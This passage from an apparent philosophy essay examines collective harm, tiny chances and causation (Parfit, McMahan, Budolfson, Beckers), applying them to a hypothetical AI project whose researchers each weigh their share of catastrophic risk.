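Parfit's side can reply with an analogy to height. If each person in a row is a hair's breadth taller than the one before, nobody can see the difference between neighbours, but anyone can see that the last person is taller than the first. We conclude that our eyes missed something, rather than doubt that "taller than" is consistent. But we can measure height with a ruler, and Shrader-Frechette is right that we have no such instrument for pain. Chappell's proof avoids part of her objection, because it needs only the principle that if A feels the same as B and B feels the same as C, then A feels the same as C.

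She also objects that it is hard in practice to tell which acts belong to the group that causes a harm. The United States exposed roughly 400,000 servicemen to fallout from nuclear tests between 1951 and 1962. By her account, the government denied responsibility for the supposedly unnoticeable effects of single exposures, arguing that the many other exposures needed to cause noticeable harm had not happened. This is a serious objection to the group explanation, but it has less force against Parfit's later view, since he no longer thought an act had to belong to such a group to be wrong.

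She proposes replacing talk of unnoticeable pain with talk of risk. An act can harm someone by making a later injury more likely, even if the person feels nothing at the time. She cites an official estimate that one rad, a unit of radiation dose, causes about 0.0002 cancers. If 5,000 people each receive one rad, about one of them can be expected to get cancer from it. Scientists can try to measure this effect, and nobody has to decide whether any of the 5,000 felt slightly worse that day. She expects Parfit to object that her view leaves the puzzle about comparing pains unsolved. She answers that the puzzle affects only a few words, such as "painful" and "red", while most real harms involve physical changes that scientists could in principle detect.

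### May someone stop tiny harms by force?

McMahan sets aside the dispute about unnoticeable pain by supposing that the victims can barely feel each shock. He asks what a third party may do to stop the torturers. His answer depends on how wrong their acts are, so he first compares the torturers with another group, the Inflictors. Each of a thousand Inflictors gives one faint shock to each of a thousand people, and no two Inflictors share a victim, so a million people each feel a mild annoyance for eight hours.

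An Inflictor causes as many faint pains as a Harmless Torturer. Yet McMahan thinks that she acts much less wrongly, and that this would be hard to deny even if she had five thousand victims. The total of the small pains therefore can't be the whole explanation. He thinks it also matters how badly off the victims already are, so that adding a faint pain to someone's agony is worse than giving the same pain to someone who is otherwise comfortable. It doesn't matter where the rest of the agony comes from. Someone who adds a shock to the pain of 999 insect bites acts as wrongly as a Harmless Torturer. (Part of the contrast might also come from how pain builds up, if a thousand faint pains at once hurt more than a thousand times as much as one.)

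McMahan assumes that it would be permissible to kill a torturer to stop him from inflicting eight hours of agony on one victim, if nothing less would stop him. Killing one Harmless Torturer while the other 999 carry on would be disproportionate, because it would barely reduce anybody's suffering. Even breaking his fingers might be too much. But if the only choice were between killing all thousand and killing none, McMahan thinks it would be permissible to kill them all, since otherwise torturers could escape serious defensive force just by rewiring their buttons.

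If a defender could kill any number of the torturers, the answer is less exact. Killing ten would achieve too little to justify the deaths, and killing all thousand would be excessive because the last few would be only a nuisance once the others were dead. McMahan thinks that a wide range of numbers in between would be permissible and that none is best. If all thousand torturers shared one victim, he would not allow any of them to be killed, because the killings would take away up to 50,000 years of life to spare one person eight hours of pain. He acknowledges that some philosophers would permit more killing than he does and others less.

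None of this would justify violence against AI researchers. McMahan's torturers mean to cause agony, are certain to cause it, and can't be stopped without violence. The thousand researchers in the project don't intend anyone's death, and the system they build would probably kill nobody. McMahan also holds that nobody is liable to harm that is morally unnecessary, and violence against the researchers would be unnecessary because governments can stop a project by law.

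### From small pains to small risks

The end of humanity would be a single event that either happens or doesn't, rather than a sum of small pains. It also wouldn't be unnoticeable in Parfit's sense, since a person's death isn't too small an effect for her to notice. But the chance that it happens can grow in small steps, so the closest match to the Harmless Torturers is Shrader-Frechette's idea of added risk.

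Suppose the thousand-researcher project had no threshold and each researcher's work increased the danger equally. Each would then account for 0.01 percentage points of the 10% chance of catastrophe, which is a 1-in-10,000 risk of death for each of 8 billion people. Nobody would notice this added risk, but it would amount to 800,000 expected deaths, which a researcher could prevent by resigning. That number is also her equal share of the total expected deaths because, as Parfit noted, the effect of one more act equals the average effect when all the acts add up evenly.

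By Shrader-Frechette's figure, half a rad of radiation would add the same 1-in-10,000 risk of cancer. If 8 billion people each received half a rad, about 800,000 of them would almost certainly get cancer as a result. But the researcher's work would most likely affect nobody, though it would have a 1-in-10,000 chance of making the difference between everyone living and everyone dying. The two acts have the same expected number of victims, although someone who thinks extinction is worse than the sum of the individual deaths would judge the researcher's act to be worse.

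Thinking in terms of risk also removes one of McMahan's reasons for treating the Inflictors leniently. A faint pain is trivial if nobody adds to it, whereas a death is a grave harm even if only one person's act put the victim at risk. A lone researcher who added a 1-in-10,000 risk of death for 8 billion people could not excuse herself by saying that nobody else was adding to the risk. People accept small risks every day, but usually for some benefit or by choice, and she would be imposing this one on everybody. That weakens the defense that each person would lose very little.

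The comparison holds only if the risks add evenly. With the original threshold and buffer, a researcher who joins 999 others adds no risk, just as a helper adds nothing by pouring her pint into a full cart.

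## Does a tiny chance of making the difference count?

The last helper can see that the cart is already full, but most people who contribute to a joint result don't know how many others have contributed, so each has some chance of making the difference. That chance is often tiny. The third mistake on Parfit's list is to treat it as zero, even when very many lives depend on it.

In *Correspondence*, a letter to a philosophy journal, Parfit (1981) gave the example of a nuclear engineer. Most people think an engineer should worry about a one-in-a-million chance of killing a million people, which amounts to one expected death, even though it might be silly to worry about the same chance of accidentally killing one person.

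In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit added that tiny chances also matter when people take them many times. Suppose each component of a reactor has a one-in-a-million chance each day of failing and causing a catastrophe. A hundred reactors with 1,000 such components each would run that risk a million times in ten days, and the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time would be about 63%.

Parfit applied the same arithmetic to voting. On one estimate, a voter in a large and closely contested American state had a 1-in-100-million chance of deciding a presidential election. If the better candidate would make the country's then 200 million people $50 better off on average, the total benefit would be $10 billion, and one vote would have an expected benefit of $100. That could easily be worth an hour of someone's time, even though the vote would almost certainly not decide the election.

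### The reply to the inefficacy argument

Several philosophers have used expected differences to answer the inefficacy argument. Their usual example is a shopper who thinks buying a factory-farmed chicken is harmless because no farm will raise fewer birds if she buys something else. In *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, Budolfson (2018) quotes several versions of this reply before criticizing it.

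In Alastair Norcross's version, each American eats 25 chickens a year, and the industry cuts production only when another 10,000 people stop eating chicken. It then raises 250,000 fewer birds a year. Someone who gives up chicken has perhaps a 1-in-10,000 chance of triggering that cut, so she can expect to spare 25 birds a year, the same number she used to eat. Peter Singer likewise considered a 1-in-10,000 chance of saving 100,000 chickens as good as the certainty of saving ten.

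Kagan argued that a shopper doesn't need to know where the threshold is. If every *T* purchases trigger an order for another *T* chickens, she has about a 1-in-*T* chance of triggering the order. The expected effect of her purchase is therefore an order for about one more chicken, whatever *T* is.

The most likely result is still that nothing changes. But Broome (2013) points out in *A small chance of disaster* that the option most likely to turn out best can be the wrong choice if it creates a small chance of a great disaster.

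### What a researcher believes about the others

In the thousand-researcher project, one researcher's work is pivotal only if exactly 699 of the other 999 people work. The expected difference she makes is the probability of that multiplied by 800 million deaths, so it depends on what she believes about the others.

| What she believes about the other 999 | Chance that exactly 699 work | Expected deaths she prevents by leaving |
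|---|---|---|
| Any number from 0 to 999 is equally likely to work | 1/1,000 | 800,000 |
| Any number from 500 to 999 is equally likely to work | 1/500 | 1.6 million |
| Each works with a probability of 0.9, independently | About 4 × 10⁻⁶⁹ | About 3 × 10⁻⁶⁰ |
| At least 700 are certain to work | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, exactly one of the 1,000 possible numbers of colleagues makes her pivotal, so her expected difference equals her equal share of the total. It would be the same if the project needed 200 researchers or 900. *Utilitarianism and Voting* uses a similar simple case, in which all possible election scores are equally likely, but calls it very unrealistic.

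In the second row, she has ruled out 500 of the possible numbers but not 699, so her chance of making the difference doubles and her expected difference is twice her equal share. If she had instead ruled out every number below 800, her expected difference would be zero.

The third row treats each colleague's decision as a separate toss of a weighted coin. The chance that exactly 699 of them work is:

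[999! / (699! × 300!)] × 0.9⁶⁹⁹ × 0.1³⁰⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁶⁹

On average 899 colleagues would work. The number would rarely differ from that by more than 30, and it would practically never fall to 699. But if each colleague worked with a probability of 0.7, the average would be 699, her chance of being pivotal would be about 1 in 36, and her expected difference would be about 22 million deaths.

### What is wrong with tossing coins

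Barnett (2020), in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome*, discusses a similar jump in an example from the philosopher Jason Brennan. An election has 122,293,322 voters, and electing the better candidate would be worth $33 billion to the public. The expected value of one more vote for her is $4.77 × 10⁻²⁶⁵⁰ if each voter independently has a 50.5% chance of supporting her, but more than a million dollars if that chance is exactly 50%.

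Barnett blames the model's coin tosses. The more coins one tosses, the more closely the result follows the average, so in this model an upset is practically impossible when a candidate is slightly ahead. Real forecasts aren't nearly that reliable. Barnett found twelve US Senate races between 2010 and 2018 in which the poll leader lost.

Barnett also offers an estimate that doesn't rely on coin tosses. Suppose a million other people vote and the weaker candidate has a 10% chance of winning. Barnett assumes that if the favourite fails to win a majority, there is at least an even chance that she comes within ten percentage points of her opponent. She therefore has at least a 5% chance of getting between 45% and 50% of the vote. About 50,000 results lie in that range, and he assumes that a tie is at least as likely as any result that is worse for her. So the chance of a tie is at least 5% divided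 by 50,000, or one in a million.

A one-in-a-million chance is enough to justify voting if the average benefit to each person is more than twice the burden of casting a vote. The factor of two arises because Barnett assumes that a coin toss would settle a tie, so a vote that breaks one raises the chance of victory only from one half to one. *The Case for Voting to Change the Outcomes Is Weaker* (Liron and Enoch 2023) disputes the strength of Barnett's case.

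The third row of the table has the same weakness as Brennan's example. Researchers at one company share news and managers, and a single alarming test result might persuade hundreds of them to leave together. The row also assumes that the researcher knows the probability is 0.9. If she thought every probability from 0 to 1 was equally likely, the chance that exactly 699 colleagues work would be 1 in 1,000, as in the first row.

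She might also be unsure about the threshold. Suppose all 999 colleagues are certain to work, but nobody knows how many researchers the project needs. Her work makes the difference only if the project needs all 1,000. If any threshold from 1 to 1,000 is equally likely, the chance of that is 1 in 1,000, and she can again expect to prevent 800,000 deaths by leaving. If any threshold from 801 to 1,000 is equally likely, she can expect to prevent 4 million. Her expected effect in the fourth row is zero only because she knows both that 700 others will work and that 700 are enough.

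### Budolfson's T-shirts

Budolfson argues that people often know roughly how far they are from a threshold. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of each month. He has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000, and a neighbour burns the rest in his stove. If Richard ever sold more than 18,000 in a month, he would print 25,000 the next month.

One more sale could therefore cause Richard to print 5,000 extra shirts. By Kagan's reasoning, a buyer should expect to cause about one more shirt to be printed, which would require a 1-in-5,000 chance of triggering the larger print run. But a buyer who knows Richard's sales record can be almost certain that he won't sell exactly 18,001 shirts this month, so her expected effect is close to zero.

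Budolfson argues that people are wrong to assume that each person has a 1-in-*n* chance of being pivotal just because *n* people are involved. That assumption might be reasonable if they knew nothing else, but they know that supply chains contain buffers. For example, supermarkets sell some of their unsold meat for dog food, so they can sell one chicken fewer without ordering fewer from the farm.

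The thousand-researcher project has a buffer like Richard's. If a researcher knows that 1,000 people are working and that 700 would be enough, she knows the project is as safely above its threshold as Richard's sales are below his. Budolfson also points out that factory farmers could waste more meat to ensure that no single purchase made a difference. If only expected differences mattered, raising more animals to suffer would make each purchase harder to criticize. Similarly, a company could reduce each researcher's expected difference to zero by hiring more people than it needed.

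Consequentialists could accept that verdict and say that an individual has no reason to refuse when refusing achieves nothing. But Budolfson is attacking the claim that consequentialism can condemn these acts because of their expected results, and his example refutes Kagan's general argument for that claim. The example doesn't show how many real choices resemble Richard's business.

### How much do people know about the buffer?

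Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, replies that buffers move thresholds further apart but don't remove them. A purchase is then less likely to cross a threshold, but crossing one can have a larger effect. To know that her purchase will do nothing, a shopper would need to know how many chickens other people will buy and where the thresholds are. Hedden thinks that not even industry experts know this about the world chicken market.

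Budolfson also argues that ranchers hardly respond to small changes in the price of cattle. They tend to raise as many animals as they can afford and feed them less when times are bad. Hedden answers that a rancher's profits this year affect how many animals he can afford next year and whether he stays in business. The chance that one purchase changes either outcome is tiny, but the effect could last for years.

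In *Counting Your Chickens*, Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022) support the reply with economic data. They cite an estimate that if Americans bought an extra million chickens, farms would raise about 760,000 more. Each purchase therefore adds 0.76 chickens on average, and the first could add far less only if some later ones added more. But a million purchases spread across the country in one week would come to fewer than three per supermarket, so there is little reason to think the first would differ much from the rest.

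No one knows exactly how many chickens Americans will eat in a year. Isaacs and colleagues suppose that a shopper is about 95% sure the number will be between 9.58 and 9.62 billion. Even if production jumps at certain numbers, she doesn't know how close the total is to a jump, so the expected effect of her purchase is an average over many possible totals. On these assumptions, they calculate that buying one chicken adds at least 0.68 chickens to expected production, although they warn against taking the figure literally.

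They also answer the argument that a long supply chain keeps one shopper's decision from affecting production. If shops and wholesalers each passed on only 10% of the changes in their orders, one purchase would have only 1% of the effect it would otherwise have. But the same would be true of every purchase, so the total effect of a million purchases would also fall to 1%. Since large changes in demand do affect production, the supply chain can't be blocking nearly that much of the effect.

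If 301 people resigned from the thousand-researcher project, they would together prevent 800 million expected deaths, or about 2.7 million each on average. But the first 300 resignations would prevent none of those deaths. A researcher who knows that all 1,000 are working knows that her resignation would be the first, so unlike a buyer in the chicken market, she can't use the average to estimate the effect of her choice.

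Hedden grants that ignorance may not help if thresholds and demand move together. In the T-shirt case, a customer might not know Richard's sales or the number that would make him print more, but still know that he tries to keep them far apart. Hedden doubts that this happens with chickens, because no single producer controls the market. But a company that builds an AI system controls its own hiring. If it always hires 300 more researchers than it needs, a new researcher can be fairly confident that she isn't pivotal, even if she doesn't know how many people the project needs.

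But she would rarely be completely certain. In *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences*, Chappell argues that Budolfson's objection requires other people's behaviour to be highly predictable. Someone thinking of changing her behaviour for moral reasons should be unsure how many others will soon do the same. A researcher considering resigning because of the danger has some reason to think her colleagues might be considering it too.

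Even a little doubt can matter a great deal. Suppose she is 99% certain that all 999 of her colleagues will stay, and in the remaining 1%, every number of colleagues from 0 to 999 is equally likely to stay. Her chance of being pivotal is then 1 in 100,000, and her expected difference is 8,000 deaths. That is a hundredth of her equal share, but still far more than almost anyone would risk for a job.

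### Where the method runs out

In *The Problem of Collective Impact*, Nefsky argues that some acts have no chance of making a difference, and that others have a chance so small that we can say they won't make one "for all practical purposes". She concludes that appeals to small chances can't solve the whole problem, and that we need to explain how someone can help to bring about an outcome without making a difference to it.

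The first part of this argument is right about the table's last row, where the chance of being pivotal is zero and so no amount of harm gives a reason to leave. The second part is less persuasive when the stakes are this high. A 1-in-100,000 chance of being pivotal is small enough to ignore in many everyday decisions, but not when it means 8,000 expected deaths.

To support her doubt about tiny differences, Nefsky imagines a version of the Harmless Torturers in which all thousand torture the same victim and each gets a pleasant back massage for taking part. Each adds so little pain that the massage seems to outweigh it, which would make his act permissible. Chappell answers that a tiny increase in pain could still be a serious harm if it lasted for decades, and that it may matter more because the victim is already so badly off. If the massages were worth more than all the pain the torturers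 cause, Chappell thinks the case would raise a question about weighing benefits against harms, not about whether one person can make a difference.

A researcher in the project would make an enormous difference if she made any, so this doubt doesn't apply to her. But she too may get benefits from taking part, such as a good salary and interesting work. Those benefits clearly don't outweigh 800,000 expected deaths, but even a benefit as small as a free lunch would outweigh her expected difference if it were 3 × 10⁻⁶⁰ deaths.

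Hedden defends the use of expected differences, but he describes two kinds of case in which the usual calculation fails. In the first, infinitely many people each have a switch. Everyone goes to heaven if finitely many people flip their switches, and to hell if infinitely many do. One more flip cannot turn a finite number into an infinite one, so nobody has any chance of making the difference.

The second kind of case involves what philosophers call parity. Two options are on a par if neither is better but they aren't exactly equal. For example, a career in music might be on a par with one in law, and a slightly higher salary in law might not make law the better choice. In the same way, a series of small changes could produce an outcome worse than the original even though no single change made things worse. There would then be no threshold step, and Hedden uses a different theory of choice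 to explain why people should still do their part. The thousand-researcher project avoids both problems because it has a finite number of people and a clear threshold.

Doubting that the project is dangerous at all is a different kind of objection. Chappell complains that people often confuse the two kinds when they discuss voting. They first say that one vote makes no difference, and when someone shows them the arithmetic, they answer that nobody knows which candidate is better. That answer would apply equally to someone whose vote was certain to decide the election. Likewise, a researcher who thinks the system would be safe doesn't need to work out whether she is pivotal.

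### Should tiny chances of enormous losses guide anyone?

Some philosophers object to the multiplication because they think a sufficiently improbable outcome should not influence a decision, however good or bad it would be. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, calls this policy "discounting" and notes that it solves several difficult problems. For example, some moral theories forbid certain acts absolutely. If even the smallest chance of doing something forbidden counted, these theories would give people little guidance, since almost anything they did might turn out to be such an act.

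Giving full weight to every chance also has strange results. Suppose you can save a million people for certain. Someone offers to multiply the number by ten if you accept a 1% cut in your chance of saving them, from 100% to 99%. That looks like a good trade, and so does the next one on the same terms. After 2,000 such trades, the number of people is unimaginably large, but your chance of saving anyone is about 1 in 540 million, so you will almost certainly save no one when you could have saved a million.

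In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas call theories reckless if they keep accepting such trades. They argue that reckless theories conflict with some very plausible principles of choice and prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any finite payoff for sure. The alternative, which they call timidity, is also uncomfortable, because a timid theory at some point refuses a trade that would barely reduce the chance of success, no matter how many more lives it could save.

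Barnett doubts that ignoring tiny chances is a workable alternative, citing Parfit's reactor example. Someone who favours ignoring them could reply that the engineers should add up the risks before deciding what to ignore. That works for the reactor, because the engineers can consider all the components together. It is less clear what a single researcher should add up, since she controls only her own work.

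The chances in the thousand-researcher project aren't always tiny enough for this dispute to matter. In the first row of the table, a researcher has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being pivotal, and the finished system has a 10% chance of killing everyone. This gives her decision a 1-in-10,000 chance of making the difference between survival and extinction, which is a hundred times the chance that Parfit's engineer would be wrong to ignore. In the second row, the chance is 1 in 5,000. In the third row, the chance is extremely small, but so is the expected difference, so someone who multiplies and someone who discounts tiny chances would both ignore it.

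People might disagree about the researcher who is 99% certain that her colleagues will stay. Her chance of deciding whether humanity survives is exactly one in a million. If she ignores chances that small, she gives no weight to 8,000 expected deaths.

Discounting is hardest to defend when people apply it separately to each part of a large risk. Suppose the project had a million researchers instead of a thousand, and each thought that any number of the others, from none to all, was equally likely to work. Each one's chance of deciding whether humanity survives would be 1 in 10 million. If they all ignored chances below one in a million, the whole staff would ignore a 10% chance of extinction just because the company had divided the work among so many people. In the series of trades, the chance of saving anyone at all becomes tiny, whereas here the danger to the world stays at 10% and only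 each person's chance of affecting it is small.

Chappell defends multiplying the chance of success by the number of lives at stake, because that gives the average result if people took the same gamble many times. Over the long run, a 0.002% chance of saving a million lives would save twenty lives per attempt. Humanity could end only once, so there would be no long run to average over. Someone could reasonably give that outcome even more weight than the expected number of deaths.

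## Who is responsible when no single contribution was needed?

If a researcher is certain that at least 700 of her colleagues will stay, her expected difference is zero, so multiplying chances by lives gives her no reason to leave. Each of Parfit's two gunmen is in the same position if he knows that the other is about to fire. Suppose both gunmen's bullets pierce a man's heart at once. Under a common test for causation, an act causes a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. Either shot alone would have killed the man, so by this test neither gunman caused his death, although he plainly died because somebody shot him.

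One way to repair the test is to describe the death more precisely. If the first sniper had held his fire, the man would have died of one bullet wound instead of two, so he would not have died that exact death. But Petersson (2004) points out in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* that a breeze that nudged one of the bullets slightly would then be a cause of his death too. The philosopher David Lewis thought that ordinary language doesn't settle how much an event can change before it becomes a different event. If tiny differences count, Petersson concludes, both snipers caused the death, but if they don't, there may be no fact about which of them did. Either way, a sniper can't infer that he wasn't a cause just because the man would have died anyway.

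### Causes that belong to sets

Under the NESS test, an act is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of actual conditions that together guaranteed the outcome, regardless of what would have happened without the act. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) applies the test to the two snipers. The first sniper's shot is a set with one member, and it guarantees the man's death. Without the shot, the set is empty and guarantees nothing, so the first sniper is a cause. The second sniper is a cause for the same reason. Each researcher in the thousand-researcher project is likewise a necessary member of a set of 700. (The catastrophe also needs the 10% chance to come true, so a complete set would include whatever makes the system deadly.) She is therefore a cause, even though the project didn't need her.

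Halpern and another computer scientist, Judea Pearl, kept the idea that causes make a difference, but they allowed several events to change together. In the version of their definition that Beckers discusses, a cause is a combination of events such that the outcome would have been different if all of them had been different. Some other facts may be held fixed, and the combination must contain nothing unnecessary. Changing the first sniper's shot alone doesn't save the man, but changing both shots does, so the two shots together are the cause. Halpern also counts each part of such a combination as a cause.

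In the thousand-researcher project, the combination has 301 members, because 301 people would have to be absent to leave the project with too few researchers. The NESS test uses groups just large enough to build the system, and the Halpern-Pearl definition uses groups just large enough to stop it. Every researcher belongs to at least one group of each kind.

Beckers objects that the Halpern-Pearl definition sometimes counts people whose acts did nothing. Suppose Ada loads Ben's gun, but Ben doesn't shoot. Carl then kills a prisoner with his own gun, which Ada never touched. Carl would have held his fire if Ben had pulled the trigger, so the prisoner would have lived if Ada had left Ben's gun empty and Ben had pulled the trigger. Neither change alone would have saved him. The definition therefore treats Ada's loading and Ben's restraint as jointly causing the death, and Ada counts as a cause.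 The NESS test gives a better answer, that Ada is not a cause, because Ben never fired and so loading his gun isn't a necessary part of any set of conditions that guaranteed the death. For the same reason, a researcher whose code the project threw away would not be a cause of the finished system.

But the NESS test goes wrong when causes form a chain. Suppose the first sniper is slightly faster, so that if both fired, his bullet would make the victim collapse and the second bullet would miss. He decides not to shoot, so the victim stays on his feet and the second sniper's bullet kills him. Applied link by link, the test counts the first sniper's restraint as a cause of the death. To prevent this, Beckers adds the condition that the person must have had an alternative that would not have caused the same outcome by the same route or by part of it. If the first sniper had fired, he would have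 killed the victim by part of the same route, so his restraint doesn't count as a cause. With this condition, both snipers still count as causes when their bullets strike together.

Being a cause isn't enough to make somebody responsible, because people often can't foresee what they will cause. One proposal, which Beckers bases on work by Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner, also requires the person to have believed she could make the outcome less likely. But if each sniper is certain that the other will shoot, neither believes they can make the man's death less likely, so under this proposal nobody is responsible for it.

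Braham and van Hees ask instead whether the person could have made it less likely that her own act would be a cause. Under this test both snipers are responsible, but Beckers shows that it excuses someone who should be held responsible. A bomb will explode if either of two switches is on, and an assassin who controls the second switch thinks there is a 60% chance that someone will turn on the first. If the first switch is on and the second is off, the wiring activates an extra detonator, so leaving the second switch off counts as one of the causes. The test excuses the assassin for turning his switch on because doing so lowers his own chance of causing the explosion from 60% to 40%, even though it raises the chance of an explosion from 60% to 100%.

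Beckers therefore argues that a person should first avoid making the outcome more likely. If it is equally likely whatever she does, she should avoid being a cause of it. On this view, a researcher who is certain that the other 999 will stay is still responsible for the finished system, because she could have avoided being one of its causes by leaving. She isn't necessarily to blame, since blame also depends on, among other things, what she would have lost by leaving. But a sceptic could ask why she should care about being a cause if her leaving helps nobody.

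### Harming together

In 1984, Parfit answered that a person can take part in a harm without doing any harm herself. Overlooking this is the second mistake on his list. In his strict sense of "harm", an act harms someone only if she would have suffered less harm without it. Neither sniper harms the man in this sense, but Parfit thought that each acts wrongly because his act is "one of a set of acts that together harm other people" (quoted in Petersson).

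Parfit needed to limit who belongs to the set. If the two snipers and a passing cyclist had all acted differently, the man would have lived, but the cyclist did nothing to him. Parfit therefore defined the people who together harm someone as the smallest group such that, if they had all acted differently, that person would not have been harmed. In this case, the group is the two snipers.

The condition is harder to apply to the thousand-researcher project, because the project has no single smallest group. Any 301 researchers could have stopped it. Everyone belongs to some group of 301, but there is no reason to single out one of these groups as the one that did the harm.

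Parfit's condition can also excuse someone who kills. Suppose a poisoner has tricked a man into drinking a poison that will kill him painfully within minutes. A rescuer can save someone else's life only by doing something that also kills the poisoned man immediately and painlessly, and he does it because the man is about to die anyway. Parfit thought the rescuer acts rightly, because he benefits someone else and doesn't harm the poisoned man. If the poisoner had acted differently, the rescuer would not have killed anyone, so the smallest group consists of the poisoner alone.

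A researcher might hope for the same excuse. Suppose she joined the project only because at least 700 others were already working on it, and she would leave if their number fell below 700. If 300 of her 999 colleagues left, only 699 would remain, and she would leave too. The smallest groups that could stop the project therefore have 300 members, and she belongs to none of them. But suppose all 1,000 researchers had the same policy. Any 300 could then stop the project, because the other 700 would each see only 699 colleagues and leave too. Everyone would again belong to one of the smallest groups that could stop the project, so Parfit's condition would no longer excuse her.

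### Parfit's change of mind

In his 1988 draft, Parfit withdrew the appeal to sets. He still thought that the two gunmen together act wrongly, but no longer thought it followed that each of them does. A group can act wrongly even if no member does, just as people can be strong together even if each is weak.

Parfit was speaking here of *objective* wrongness, which depends on what people ought to do if they know all the relevant facts. Neither gunman acts wrongly in this sense, because neither makes things worse for the victim. They may still be to blame, because objective wrongness has little to do with blame. Hitler's parents acted objectively wrongly when they had him, but nobody blames them, because they could not have known what he would do. Whether an act is wrong in the ordinary sense, which Parfit called *subjective*, depends on what the person had reason to believe. Blame depends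 on that too, and on what the person intended.

The gunmen's guilt therefore depends on details that the example leaves out. If neither knew about the other, each had reason to believe that he was about to kill a man. Both attempted murder, and Parfit thought it would not be unjust to punish them as severely as a successful murderer. If they planned the shooting together, each acted wrongly when he agreed to it. The death was not yet overdetermined, because neither would have fired without the other's agreement. By agreeing, each also made the other more likely to shoot.

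The hardest version is a firing squad in which the soldiers have made no agreement and each is certain that the others will fire. Parfit could say only that we must ask why they shoot. They may be obeying orders, or they may want to shield one another from the responsibility of having killed. He thought such motives may deserve blame, depending on the details. His answer is weaker here than in the other versions because it judges the soldiers' character rather than their actions. On this view, a researcher who stayed because she liked her colleagues, knowing that 700 others would stay too, might deserve no blame.

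### The flat valley

Most people who add to an overdetermined harm aren't certain what the others will do. Parfit described their choice by imagining a map on which better outcomes lie on higher ground. The map for the two snipers has only four places, one for each combination of their choices.

| | Second sniper shoots | Second sniper holds fire |
|---|---|---|
| First sniper shoots | The man dies | The man dies |
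| First sniper holds fire | The man dies | The man lives |

The snipers start in the top left corner. Either one acting alone can move only vertically or horizontally, to another square where the man dies. They can reach the square where he lives only by moving diagonally, which they can do only together. Parfit called a starting point like this a flat valley.

In a flat valley, abstaining can't make the outcome worse, and makes it better if enough others abstain too. So if there is the slightest chance that they will, Parfit argued, each person ought to abstain, and we can explain why without mentioning sets. The thousand researchers are also in a flat valley. One researcher's departure can't make the catastrophe more likely, and would help prevent it if 300 of her colleagues also left.

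In practice, one person's leaving usually makes some difference. A researcher who leaves may lose her salary, or the project may lose its most careful tester. Even a small loss of this kind means that leaving alone makes the outcome slightly worse, although everyone leaving together would still make it much better. She is then on what Parfit called a lower peak, where any change she can make alone makes the outcome worse. To decide whether to leave, she has to weigh the loss against the chance that enough others will leave too, which is again a question of expected differences.

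Donald Regan, a philosopher and lawyer, thought such peaks revealed a flaw in act consequentialism, the theory that each act should produce the best results it can. Two people on a lower peak, like Alice and Bob with their red buttons, can both follow the theory and still get a worse result than they could have reached together. Parfit answered that this is not a flaw in a theory about single acts. He argued that when I ask what I should do, your choice is part of my circumstances.

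People who want the best outcome can also often guess what the others will do. Parfit described two rescuers who can't communicate and must choose the same one of three plans. The first plan saves nine lives, and the second and third save ten each. If both rescuers understand the situation, each should choose the first plan because it stands out and each can expect the other to choose it, even though it saves fewer lives. Researchers who hoped to leave together might similarly choose an obvious moment, such as the day after an alarming test result.

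### What connects one act to the joint harm?

Parfit credited much of his new view to the philosopher Frank Jackson, who later argued that the second "mistake" was not a mistake. Petersson reports two of Jackson's main objections. The first is that in real life neither gunman could be completely certain that his shot would make no difference, so one can condemn each for the harm he risked. The second is that if one gunman holds his fire, the victim still dies and the only change is who kills him, which consequentialists aren't supposed to care about.

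Ben Eggleston defended Parfit by distinguishing what makes an outcome better from what makes a person's conduct better. He used a case of Jackson's, in which you will kill both of your parents unless I kill one of them. Consequentialists think I should kill one, so Eggleston argued that they can care who does the killing when they judge conduct. Petersson is rightly unconvinced, since my conduct is better only because one person dies instead of two.

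Eggleston also thought Parfit's 1984 answer had an awkward implication. If an act is wrong because it belongs to a harmful set of acts, then merely taking part seems to matter, whatever one's own act does. Petersson tries to avoid this by arguing that each sniper's act is wrong because it *tends* to cause the death. Each bullet starts a process that would kill the man if nothing else killed him first, and that is also why the act belongs to the set.

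Petersson illustrates why taking part isn't what matters with a diner who eats bad salmon and then has an unrelated brain haemorrhage. Either would have killed him at exactly the same time. Both were bad for him, although a haemorrhage doesn't take part in anything. Similarly, if overfishing wiped out the cod off Newfoundland, a fisherman belongs to the group that did it because of what he did to the cod, whether or not he was in the fishermen's union.

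Petersson also doubts that Parfit's sets of acts do harm in Parfit's own strict sense. To test whether the pair of shots harmed the man, we have to imagine that the pair never happened. But the pair would also not have happened if only one sniper had fired, and the man would still have died.

A referee gave Petersson a difficult case, in which one of the two shots also saves somebody else's life. That gunman seems to do nothing wrong, although his shot tends to kill the victim just as much as before. Petersson agrees that the gunman acts rightly, but says something about the act is still bad. If the gunman could have saved the same life without shooting at anyone, shooting would have been wrong.

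The idea of a tendency fits the snipers better than the researchers, because each bullet could kill by itself but one researcher could never finish the system alone. At most, her work tends to contribute to it, as each fisherman's catch tended to contribute to the loss of the cod. That comes close to calling her a cause under the NESS test, and a consequentialist can still ask why being a cause matters when nothing would change without her. Petersson argues only that people who agree with Parfit about the snipers need to rely on something like tendencies rather than participation.

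### The chance of being a cause

Christian Barry and Gerhard Øverland proposed a moral constraint based on the chance of being a cause of harm. *Individual contributions to collective harm* (2019) retells their example of Robinson, who lives on a small island in a lake. Tom and fifty other people shovel garden waste into the lake until the water rises and Robinson drowns. Forty loads would have been enough, so Robinson would have drowned even if Tom had kept his waste at home.

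For Barry and Øverland, who contributed depends on how the water rose. If the 51 people shovelled one after another, the first forty drowned Robinson and the other eleven contributed nothing to his death. If they all shovelled at the same moment, part of each load helped to raise the water, and all 51 contributed. Tom may not know in advance whether he will contribute to the death. According to Barry and Øverland, the risk that he will is a reason for him not to shovel, and it is a stronger reason if the risk is higher or the harm is worse. Other considerations can outweigh it, so Tom may shovel if he must to save his own life.

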